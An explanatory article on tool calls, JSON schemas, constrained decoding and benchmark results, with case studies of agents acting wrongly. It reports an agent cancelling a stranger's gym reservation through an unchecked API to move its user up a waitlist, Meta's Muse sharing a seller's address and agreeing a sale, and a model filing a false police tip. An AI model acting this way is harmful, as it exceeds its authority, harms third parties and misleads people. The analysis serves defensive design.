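# Structured tool calls and JSON action schemas as formal languages for agent alignment

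## How a tool call works as a program in a small formal language

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to cancel a booking, issue a refund or change a file. It usually does this through a tool call, a structured message that names a function and gives the arguments for the software to execute it with. Most tool calls are in JSON, a plain notation for data that consists of names, values, braces and brackets. An agent is a language model that works through a task by making these calls in a loop, reading the result of each one before it writes the next.

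Tool calls matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because agents act through them. They are also much easier to check than prose, since a short program can establish whether a call has the right form. It is harder to judge whether the call was the right one to make, but anyone who trains an agent by reward or supervises one as it works has to make that judgment.

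### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer of a travel site holds two hotel bookings, B-1042 in Lisbon and B-1043 in Porto, and asks the site's agent to cancel the Lisbon one and email a confirmation. The developers have given the agent one function, `cancel_booking(booking_id, notify)`. They describe it in a tool schema, a machine-readable statement of the tool's name, arguments, types and permitted values. Like most developers they use the JSON Schema language for the arguments:

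```json
{
  "name": "cancel_booking",
  "description": "Cancel a hotel booking.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_id": { "type": "string" },
      "notify": { "type": "string", "enum": ["email", "sms", "none"] }
    },
    "required": ["booking_id", "notify"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The application sends the model the customer's request together with this schema. For the model the schema is more text to read: according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, its interface inserts the definitions into the system message in a syntax familiar to the models from training. The model then writes its call:

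```json
{ "name": "cancel_booking",
  "arguments": { "booking_id": "B-1042", "notify": "email" } }
```

No booking has changed yet. Prakash (2025) stresses in *Function calling using LLMs* that the model only creates a data structure describing the call, and a separate program carries it out. Even tools as powerful as a command line work this way. In Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the bash and text-editor tools run in the developer's own application. The developer's application now parses the model's text into a data object and validates the object against the schema. If both steps succeed, it passes the two arguments to the booking system, whose code marks B-1042 as cancelled, frees the room and sends the email. The system returns a result such as `{"status": "cancelled", "refund": 140}`. The application adds this result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which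 writes either a reply to the customer or another call.

Calls can fail at several points on this path, and the formats distinguish some of these failures. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools that other parties run, has two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request was faulty, such as one that names a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error covers problems such as a date in the wrong format or a breach of a business rule, and it is returned inside the result so that the model can adjust the arguments and retry. If a call runs without either error but cancels the wrong booking, it is still reported as a success.

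### Grammar and meaning

A formal language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings belong to it. The schema above acts as the grammar for `cancel_booking` calls. It allows only JSON objects with exactly two fields, a string under `booking_id` and one of three words under `notify`. A call in this language is a program consisting of a single instruction, with constants for arguments and no variables or loops.

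Software can always decide whether a given call belongs to the language, though a pathological schema can make the check slow. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023) defines a schema as a formal specification of a validation process and analyzes how long that process takes. For older versions of JSON Schema, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the input. For the 2020 version, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. The added difficulty comes from the dynamic reference, a feature whose target depends on the route by which the validator reached it. For a fixed schema, the time is still polynomial in the size of the call. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has allowed every keyword of the 2020 version in tool schemas, with new limits on the resources that some of them may consume.

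A schema also enforces only the constraints its author writes. Attouche and colleagues give an example in which an object with both of its field names misspelled passes validation, because JSON Schema by default allows unlisted fields and makes every field optional. Without the `required` and `additionalProperties` lines, `{"bokking_id": "B-1042"}` would be a valid call to `cancel_booking`.

The meaning of a call depends on the code that executes it. Two hotel chains could publish the schema above word for word, yet one chain's code might refund the customer while the other's charges the full price and erases the record. The same string would then have different effects at each chain, and inspecting the schema would not reveal them. The `description` field, which is English prose for the model, doesn't solve this problem because no validator compares it with the code. It does affect behaviour,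 however. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) treats a tool's name, description and argument schema as instructions that influence when an agent calls it.

Standard labels for side effects have the same weakness. The Model Context Protocol lets a server, the program that offers the tools, mark each tool as read-only or destructive. The protocol's maintainers (2026) concede in a post on these labels that a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. The standard therefore calls the labels hints and requires applications to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

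### Five questions about a call

Several different things can be wrong with a call, and it helps to ask about them separately.

- **Well-formed:** does the text parse as JSON?
- **Schema-valid:** does the call satisfy every rule in the tool schema?
- **Executable:** will the receiving system actually run it in its present state?
- **Authorised:** does the person behind the agent have the right to make this call, whether or not the system checks?
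- **Intended:** does the call do what the user meant by the request?

Each call in the table passes the questions in the rows above it but fails the one in its own row. In every row, the customer's request is to cancel Lisbon and confirm by email.

| Question | Arguments of a call that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | `{"booking_id": "B-1042" "notify": "email"}` | The comma between the two fields is missing |
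| Schema-valid | `{"booking_id": "B-1042", "notify": "yes"}` | "yes" is not one of the three permitted values |
| Executable | `{"booking_id": "B-9999", "notify": "email"}` | No booking has this number |
| Authorised | `{"booking_id": "B-2210", "notify": "email"}` | The booking exists but belongs to another customer |
| Intended | `{"booking_id": "B-1043", "notify": "email"}` | This is the customer's own Porto booking |

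A checker needs more information with each row. The text and the schema are enough for the first two. Executability depends on the database, and the answer can change if someone else cancels the booking between the check and the execution. The checker must know who owns what to judge authority. It would need to know what the customer had in mind to judge intent. The request is good evidence of that, but it is sometimes ambiguous, for example if the customer has two bookings in Lisbon.

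Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, make similar distinctions. Their "interface validity" covers the first two questions and their "execution validity" the third, while a schema-valid call that is unproductive or wrong for the task counts as "semantic misuse". The last question takes a lot of work to answer. To measure semantic misuse, they listed the acceptable sequences of calls for every task and scored a valid call as misuse when it fitted none of them. That is feasible in a test environment where the experimenters have planted the fault that the agent must find, but there is no such list for a live customer's request.

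The B-2210 call is what security researchers call a confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the person asking does not have. The agent's credential opens every booking on the site, but the customer has a right to only two. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore frame the security question around the specific action and the person whose authority it exercises, which a valid credential does not settle. Under the Model Context Protocol's similar guidance for developers, an identifier that a model carries from one call to the next confers no rights, so a server that knows who is calling should check that caller's authority every time.

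A tool call can be authorised without being what the user intended, as the Porto call was. It can also be intended but unauthorised, as when a customer asks the agent to cancel a colleague's booking. Sometimes the agent should abstain, meaning that it makes no tool call because none is appropriate. For example, a customer who asks whether the Lisbon booking is still refundable only wants an answer. Developers can prevent the agent from abstaining without noticing. OpenAI's interface has a setting that requires the model to call at least one function, so if `cancel_booking` is the only tool, the model has to respond to a question about refunds with a cancellation call.

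### Closed lists, free text and code

How much a schema helps depends on the kind of argument. `notify` accepts only three values, so a developer can test them all before launch, and validation rejects anything else. OpenAI's guide goes further and encourages developers to design schemas that cannot express invalid states. Its example of a bad design is `toggle_light(on, off)`, which allows a call that switches the light on and off at once. The guide also advises against making the model fill in what the application already knows. If the customer has the Lisbon booking open on the screen, the application can supply the booking number itself and offer the model `cancel_booking(notify)`, so that the model cannot make the Porto mistake.

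The schema accepts any string as `booking_id`. A stricter schema could require a B, a hyphen and four digits, but ten thousand strings would still pass, including other customers' booking IDs. The possible damage is limited because the receiving code treats the string as data to look up, so the worst outcome of one call is one wrong cancellation.

With a string of code that ceiling disappears. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes a sample tool, `execute_sql`, that runs commands in the SQL database language. Its schema gives the `query` argument the type "string" and a one-line description. An agent with this tool could cancel the Lisbon booking as follows:

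```sql
UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 'B-1042'
```

The same command without its `WHERE` clause cancels every booking on the site. Both versions are strings, so both are valid under the schema. The same problem arises with shell commands and with Python code that an agent sends to an execution tool. `query` and `booking_id` have the same type in the schema, but the receiving software uses them differently, and careless software can erase that difference. A booking system that pastes an unchecked `booking_id` into an SQL command will run whatever an attacker puts there.

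The developers of `cancel_booking` wrote its code once and can read, test and correct it. When a tool takes code as an argument, each call brings a new program, and a person or another program would have to work out in advance what it will do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, rules out a general procedure for this. It states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

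No checker can determine for every script whether it deletes bookings. For any program P that leaves the bookings alone, we can write a script that runs P and then deletes all bookings. This script deletes bookings exactly when P halts, so a perfect checker could also be used to determine whether P halts. That is the halting problem, which has no general solution.

The theorem concerns all programs at once, so individual programs can still be easy to check. A command to list the files in a folder, for example, clearly deletes nothing. A checker may also reject every program that it cannot prove harmless, though it will then block many harmless ones. Developers can also restrict the language. OpenAI lets them attach a grammar to a tool that takes free-form input, and a grammar that admits only simple read queries would exclude the `UPDATE` command above. Or developers can limit what the program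 is able to reach instead of predicting what it will do. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers point to network controls and sandboxing (running the code in a closed-off environment) for a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

### One step of constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents faults that validation would catch only after the model has written the call. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. With constrained decoding, a component first tests each token against the text so far and blocks those that would break the grammar or schema. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) calls this component the completion engine.

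Suppose the model has written `{"booking_id": "B-1042", "notify": "` and must produce the next token. The numbers in this example are made up, and each word counts as one token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After masking | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.45 | no | 0 | 0 |
| email | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| true | 0.15 | no | 0 | 0 |
| sms | 0.08 | yes | 0.08 | 0.20 |
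| none | 0.02 | yes | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Masking sets the two forbidden tokens to zero, which leaves a total of 0.40. Renormalising divides what remains by 0.40 so that the probabilities again add up to one. The software then draws from the last column. Before the mask "yes" was the likeliest token; now the call cannot contain it. In symbols, with $h$ for everything written so far, $\pi$ for the model's probabilities and $A(h)$ for the set of allowed tokens:

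$$q(z \mid h) = \frac{\pi(z \mid h)}{\alpha(h)} \ \text{ if } z \in A(h), \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad \alpha(h) = \sum_{a \in A(h)} \pi(a \mid h)$$

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call $\alpha(h)$ the feasible mass. They show that one step shifts the model's distribution by $\log(1/\alpha(h))$, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With a feasible mass of 0.40, the shift is about 0.92. At the opening brace the shift can be far larger, because a model that would normally begin with a word like "Ok" gives the brace very little probability. The shifts add up over the whole output and can reduce accuracy.

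One problem with step-by-step masking is that it chooses each token locally, so it can favour a token that looks good at that step but leads only to poor endings. Ideally, the software would sample from the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the valid ones. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that this would require summing the probabilities of all valid completions, which is generally impractical.

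Blocking invalid tokens takes little compute. In the common method, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), software converts the schema into a regular expression and then into a finite-state machine, and lists the permitted tokens for each state in advance. During generation, the software only has to look up the mask for the current state in a table. Schemas that nest to any depth need a fuller grammar and a parser. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, when a developer sets `strict` to true, the company's servers compile the schema into a grammar, so a passenger-count field receives 2 and never "two".

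The developer gets a guarantee of form. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that every completed string belongs to the language of the grammar, but that generation may fail to finish and the content may be wrong. In the worked step, "sms" keeps a probability of 0.20 although the customer asked for an email. A few tokens earlier, the mask would also have allowed B-1043 in place of B-1042.

*Decode-Time Grammars* also measures this freedom by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. Fixed punctuation adds zero bits, and the choice of `notify` adds about 1.6. In a 40-token shell command, the mask still runs but blocks hardly any of the vocabulary's roughly 131,000 tokens, so the total approaches 680 bits.

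### From function calling to the formats of late 2026

Tool-call formats have become stricter about JSON while making it easier to send code. Models began writing JSON arguments for developers' functions when OpenAI announced function calling on 13 June 2023, according to AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol*, a history of that standard. Anthropic opened a public beta of its own version the following spring; the version label in its *Tool use (function calling)* is 4 April 2024. At first developers had no guarantee that the arguments would match the schema, but OpenAI added one later in 2024 with Structured Outputs and the `strict` setting. On 25 November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol as open source so that developers would not need a separate integration for every data source. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in the protocol's public repositories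 by February 2026. The revision of 28 July 2026 dropped sessions, so each request now carries its own context. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of their main software kits at close to half a billion a month. As of late 2026, OpenAI's newer interface tries to convert every function schema to strict mode by default. It also offers custom tools that take any text, including code, with or without a grammar to constrain it.

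### Reward and GRPO

Developers also train models to make better calls, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model samples an output, a program or another model assigns it a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model samples four calls for the Lisbon request, and the reward is 1 for a call that cancels B-1042 and 0 for any other. If one of the four is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right call scores +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training then raises the probability of the right call and lowers that of the rest, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference model. If the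 reward were instead 1 for any schema-valid call, the Porto cancellation would get the same reward as the Lisbon one. Under constrained decoding every finished call is schema-valid, so all four rewards would equal the group mean and the model would learn nothing from them.

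## The gym booking agent: a call that ran and should not have been made

In April 2026 an AI agent in Melbourne apparently cancelled a stranger's gym booking. This was a real call of the same kind as the B-2210 cancellation in the table above, and the gym's software carried it out. The case became public on 10 August, when Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported it as possibly the country's first known autonomous cyber attack.

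### The cancellation and the evidence for it

The user was Andrew Bird, whom Men's Fitness identifies as head of AI at the technology company Affinda. He used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on websites, calendars and other services. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, names the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Bird instructed over WhatsApp.

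The most detailed retelling of the ABC's story is The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Bird asked the agent to book him into a popular class, and the agent found that it could reserve places months further ahead than the gym allowed. He was also fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system's API, the interface other programs use to send it requests, had "zero authorisations checks" on cancelling other people's reservations. It wrote that it had tested this on the person in first place and that Bird had already moved from fourth to third.

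Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The agent reported in its next message that `createReservation` and `joinWaitlist` both rejected requests made on behalf of another member, with a 403 Forbidden error. Only `cancelReservation` lacked this check. The stranger would therefore have to rejoin at the end of the queue. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent's apology, "I should have been more careful". Bird then had the agent draft an email to the software company about the flaw, and he approved it before it went out.

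Almost all of this comes from what Bird told the ABC and from the agent's messages to him. The software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond. Bird declined to speak to the BBC and has deleted his own blog post about the incident. Information Age reports that some readers doubt the story because he works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published advice on the case a day after the story broke, but the advice (ASD, 2026) relies on the ABC's account and does not independently confirm it. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* entry dates the incident to 30 April and says the agent "reportedly" found it could cancel other members' reservations.

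The agent's messages are thus the main evidence. They suggest that a real person lost a place and that a missing check was the reason, but the software company has not confirmed either inference. Both are plausible, since a check that covers some functions and not others is an ordinary programming mistake.

The accounts also differ on the order of events. The Next Web and Men's Fitness put the cancellation before Bird's question about the waitlist, as part of the agent's earlier testing. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it after the question, and the agent's message is consistent with either order.

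### The call and the five questions

A cancellation that Bird had every right to make would have looked almost the same as the one the agent made. The function name below comes from the agent's message, and the argument and reservation numbers are invented:

```json
{ "name": "cancelReservation", "arguments": { "reservation_id": "R-4471" } }
{ "name": "cancelReservation", "arguments": { "reservation_id": "R-4468" } }
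```

Suppose the first reservation is Bird's and the second is the stranger's. If the agent's report is accurate, the server parsed the second call, accepted its form and ran it, so the call was well-formed, schema-valid and executable. But it was not authorised, because a gym member has no right to give up another member's place, even when no check prevents it.

It is harder to settle whether the call was intended. Florian Roth, a security researcher cited by The Next Web, objects to describing the agent as out of control. Bird explicitly asked whether the agent could put him first, and the gym offered no legitimate way to do that. A waitlist also has a fixed order, so nobody can move up unless someone ahead drops out or loses priority. The agent's method would have required three cancellations to get Bird to the top.

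On the other side, Bird says he never meant for anyone to lose a place, and his order to reverse the cancellation supports him. People who ask for such favours usually leave the limits unspoken. Graham Barlow writes in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* that a person understands that a request to get into a class is not a request to kick somebody else off the waitlist. ASD takes a middle position, saying that the agent completed Bird's task but in a way he had not explicitly approved. The agency calls this specification gaming, which is when an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets an objective but conflicts with the user's intention.

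Roth's argument depends on the order of events. If the agent cancelled the booking before Bird asked about the waitlist, it could not have been carrying out a request to move up.

### Four checks that might have stopped it

A stricter schema would probably have made no difference. The identifier that the agent gave Bird for the removed member is `usr_` followed by 32 hexadecimal characters. A rule requiring that pattern would presumably accept other members' identifiers too, as with the hotel's booking numbers. It would help more if `cancelReservation` took only the name of a class and the server filled in the member from the login. The gym's server would have to enforce this, because an agent that can send requests directly to the API can bypass the developer's tool. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the website showed members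 booking-window limits that the system underneath did not enforce.

An ownership check on the server would have stopped the call. It needs only a comparison between two records:

```python
if reservation.member_id != logged_in_member.id:
    return 403
```

This test requires no knowledge of what Bird asked for or why the agent made the call. A real gym would add an exception for staff, who need to cancel other people's bookings. Jungco (2026), in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*, recommends such a check for each record that an account tries to change. Neither Bird nor Anthropic could have added it, because the code belongs to the booking company. The check would also have allowed the reservations made months in advance, because they were in Bird's own name. They broke the gym's rule about dates, which needs a separate check.

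A confirmation step would have let Bird decide before the agent acted. He would probably have refused a prompt that read "Remove another member from the waitlist to move you up one place?", but he might have quickly approved one that showed only a function name and a 32-character string. Frequent prompts also wear down attention. Users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code approved 93 percent of its permission requests, according to Techlicious, and the company warns of "approval fatigue". The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been fine.

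The agent would also have been asking the wrong person to confirm. Bird's yes would have settled what he intended, but it would not have authorised the call, because only the member at the front of the queue could agree to give up the place.

A check against the user's request might well have let the call through. Suppose a second program, or a language model acting as a judge, receives Bird's question and the proposed call and must decide whether the call helps with what he asked. Bird wanted to move up, and the cancellation moved him up, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. If the program compared his position before and after the call, it would record progress from fourth to third. A judge given a narrower question, such as whether Bird had asked to cancel anyone's reservation, should answer no. The result depends on how the developer words the criterion, and a developer who is thinking about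 helpfulness is likely to choose the first wording.

### The user's request and the stranger's place

Even a perfect reading of Bird's wishes would not have protected the stranger. Some users would be happy to have a stranger's booking cancelled so they could move up the queue, and an agent that served them faithfully would cancel it. Respect for third parties is a separate requirement, and a check for it has to identify whose property or position the call changes.

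Barlow's prompts now tell agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user, to leave other people's bookings and accounts alone, and to ask before doing anything irreversible. These instructions cover the gym case closely, but they are still written in English, and the model may fail to follow them. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually reject this kind of behaviour. That would help, but whether the stranger kept their place would then depend on which model another member used.

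Australian criminal law does not easily cover this case. IBTimes UK lists three offences in the Commonwealth Criminal Code that might apply, but each requires proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Bird apparently learned of the cancellation only afterwards. IBTimes UK found no reports of charges and no public finding by any police force or regulator that the incident was an attack.

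### "Allow Always": the Muse sale

The dispute over Meta's Muse, a personal assistant that can send messages and negotiate for its user, was about a permission the user had actually given. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, asked Muse to handle inquiries about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. He entered his address as the pickup location. For Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always" rather than "Allow One Time".

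Muse then agreed on a price with a buyer, sent him the address and arranged a pickup, all without Robb's knowledge. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives the times from Robb's screenshots. Robb was not at home when the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. The buyer received an automatic "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27 and left without the keyboard at 9:38.

Robb later said he had picked "Allow Always" "thinking it would still send approvals to accept offers later down the line" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address*, 2026, which relays the Guardian's reporting). He thought of answering a question and closing a deal as separate actions, but the software does both by sending a message. Permission to use a messaging tool covers any text the tool can send, including an acceptance, a home address or a false statement, unless the developer distinguishes between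 types of message.

In Muse, a component called the Sentinel controls the agent's contact with the outside world. According to SiliconANGLE, it looks for an existing policy that authorises an action and asks the user only if it finds none. Robb's choice seems to have supplied that policy. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the company's review found no breach of privacy controls.

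Muse had given Robb a different explanation, saying it had wrongly combined his pickup location with his approval of automatic replies. It added, "I never asked for consent." That message is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its past actions without access to what caused them. The review of the logs is better evidence of what the system had on record. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech account, says Robb went through the records with Meta's team and then acknowledged the permission. He and Singleton can both be right, because the permission on record covered the messages even though Robb had not meant to allow a sale.

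A narrower permission would have brought the two closer together. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit permissions to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time. Robb could then have allowed replies about availability and kept the acceptance of offers for himself, if the prompt had made the difference clear. Meta has told him it will make the prompt clearer. In the meantime, he told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it. By his count, it still gave the address to five people. If the standing permission was still in force, a check of stored permissions alone would have allowed those messages too.

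Like the gym member, the buyer was a third party who had not agreed to any of this. He had brought his wife and daughter along and believed throughout that he was writing to Robb. Robb has since suggested that Meta label such replies "Sent By Muse".

### A completed form with a false report in it

The message "Yep I'm here!" was permitted but untrue, and none of the five questions directly covers truth. In a more serious case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders during an Anthropic evaluation in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed the problem in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

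A website can require a tip to include a date, a place and a description, and it can reject a future date or a street that does not exist, but an invented sighting can still pass these checks. The gym's server had the information it needed, because its database listed the owner of each reservation. Police have no such record to compare a tip with, and finding out whether it is true may take an investigation. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that the tip in this case ended up marked as spam. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

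## What forcing valid output changes, and what it leaves wrong

Constrained decoding guarantees that every finished call fits its schema. In 2026 several researchers measured what else it changes, scoring validity and correctness separately. Some also counted how often a model still declined to call a tool when none was appropriate. The effect depends mostly on the kind of mistakes the model made without constrained decoding.

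### Comparing a call with the expected one

One common way to score correctness comes from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark that gives a model a request and some function definitions and checks the call it writes. A parser turns the call into an abstract syntax tree, with the function's name at the top and each argument's name and value below it. The scorer compares this tree with the expected call's tree, so spacing and argument order don't affect the score. The method extends easily to thousands of functions because it doesn't require running them.

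In a sample question from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a simplified version of the benchmark, a user asks for the chance of getting exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The schema requires only two integers and a decimal number, so it accepts several wrong calls.

| Arguments the model writes | Fits the schema? | Matches the expected call? |
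|---|---|---|
| `p=0.6, n=20, k=5` | yes | yes |
| `n=5, k=20, p=0.6` | yes | no, it swaps rolls and sixes |
| `n=20, k=5, p=60.0` | yes | no, 60% is 0.6 |
| `n="twenty", k=5, p=0.6` | no | no |

A request can also need more than one call. In an example from NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation*, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and New York, and the expected answer is two `get_weather` calls. A single call for San Francisco would be valid but would answer only half the question.

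In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran three open-weight models on BFCL's simple Python questions, with and without a schema constraint on the decoder. Each model answered 40 questions with each of five random seeds.

| Model | Valid, free | Valid, constrained | Correct, free | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
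| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls every time, so the constraint did not change their accuracy. Qwen's validity rose by 15.5 points and its accuracy by 5.5. Verma thinks the accuracy gain probably came from calls that were right in substance but malformed, though the book does not include the item-by-item changes that would confirm this.

The other ten points matter more for safety. Without the constraint, 32.5% of Qwen's calls were valid but wrong, and a parser would have stopped another 15.5%. With the constraint, every call parses, and 42.5% are valid but wrong. For each extra correct call, the constraint let through almost two extra wrong ones. If a rejected call does no harm, the constraint is worthwhile only when a wrong call does less than about half as much harm as a correct call does good. This is likely for a weather lookup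 but may not be for a cancellation. The application could also have had the model retry a rejected call.

### Errors that a schema repairs

Some mistakes are only of form, and a constraint fixes them completely. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on 14 tasks that included function calls and extracting data from documents. The models produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks without a constraint and on all 14 with one. On a receipt, two of the models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or with a dollar sign. The constraint forced them to write numbers, which were correct, and the accuracy score for the task rose from 0 to 1.

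Such repairs can outweigh a difference in model size. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 0.986 for accuracy with a constraint, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 0.777 without one and 0.991 with one. Chavan designed the tasks by hand and ran each once per condition, so small gaps between these averages mean little, but the jump from 0.777 is large.

The gains are larger still for models prone to structural errors. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once, while ordinary models write from left to right. If a number may be written "1." or ".1", a diffusion model that chooses each character independently can produce "..". *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives an exact way to sample only valid combinations at each step. On BFCL-Live, a part of the benchmark, the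 accuracy of the model Dream-7B rose from 63.9% to 71.5% when the software took the most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. The method added less than 5% to the running time.

A closed list of names can also make ordinary models much better at choosing a tool. Restricting Qwen2.5-7B to the available names raised its correct selections on *RoTBench*, a tool-use benchmark, from 49.5% to 78.1%, according to *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025). The slowdown is modest. Verma measured 5% to 27% more time per token, and one of the two programs Chavan tried reduced output speed by less than 4%.

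### Valid calls with the wrong contents

A constraint doesn't stop a model from leaving out a step that the schema doesn't require. One of Chavan's tasks needed two calls, `search_web` and `send_email`, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without a constraint. The schema required at least one call, so the incomplete answer was valid. A developer could require two calls, but would have to know in advance that the request needs two, and the model might still have nothing to put in the second. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under one of the constraints, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scoring only checked whether the required arguments were present.

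Forcing a structure can also spoil content that the model would otherwise have got right. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B schedule 200 meetings by writing calls to `create_calendar_event`. Every call was valid whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or the decoder enforced the same structure, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. In 102 of the 104 incorrect calls, only the duration was wrong. One call turned a 30-minute meeting with Leo into a 180-minute one, which a calendar would have booked because the schema accepted any whole number from 1 upwards.

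A developer who tracked only validity would have seen 100% both times, so Ray recommends also reporting the share of outputs that are valid but wrong. On a larger set of short reasoning problems, two of Ray's three small models lost accuracy under a constraint, but the third, SmolLM2, gained because it had been bad at writing JSON on its own. SmolLM2's accuracy also changed when Ray switched to different serving software, so some of these losses may come from the software that applies the mask.

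Sigdel and Baral saw errors change from one kind to another in a small pilot with a single model of half a billion parameters. They gave the model eight software-diagnosis tasks and described the tools in either prose or JSON Schema. In both conditions, decoding was unconstrained and a validator checked each call afterwards.

| Average number per run | Tools described in prose | Tools described by schemas |
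|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed to run | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that were unproductive or wrong for the task | 0.93 | 3.03 |
| Total | 6.86 | 6.75 |

The totals are almost equal, so the schemas mostly replaced invalid calls with useless ones. Adding detailed error messages made no difference to these averages. But no run solved its task in any condition, so the pilot doesn't show whether schemas help a model that can do the tasks.

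### What masking does to an unlikely answer

Masking keeps the relative probabilities of the tokens it allows. If the model gave them all low probability, those relative probabilities can be a poor guide to what it would have done without the mask.

Suppose a hotel customer asks whether their Lisbon booking is still refundable, and the grammar lets the model output only `cancel_booking` or `None`. The probabilities below are invented, and each entry stands for the first token of an answer.

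| How the answer begins | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| "I", as in "I can't look that up" | 0.70 | 0 |
| `cancel_booking` | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| `None` | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Without the mask, the model would leave the booking alone 80% of the time, in one wording or another. With the mask, it cancels the booking two times out of three, or every time if the software always takes the likeliest token. "I can't look that up" and `None` mean the same thing here, but the grammar allows only `None`. The mask therefore removes "I can't look that up" and splits its probability two to one between cancelling and `None`.

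Over a whole output the distortions multiply. Reddy and colleagues show that a valid output $z$ ends up with the probability

$$q(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\prod_t \alpha(h_t)}$$

where $\rho(z)$ is the probability that the free model gives to the whole output and $\alpha(h_t)$ is the feasible mass at step $t$, the share of probability on allowed tokens. Outputs that pass through steps with a low feasible mass therefore get the largest boost, whether or not they are right. In one of their examples, a model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON object that holds only the answer. Under the constraint it writes 27, although x is 14. Since 27 is the value of 2x − 1, the model may have written down a number from halfway through the working.

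Verma's results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this account. On BFCL, the model already wrote valid calls, and the constraint did not lower its accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, enforcing JSON cut its accuracy from 80.5% to 55.2%. A likely reason is that the model would normally have written out some working first.

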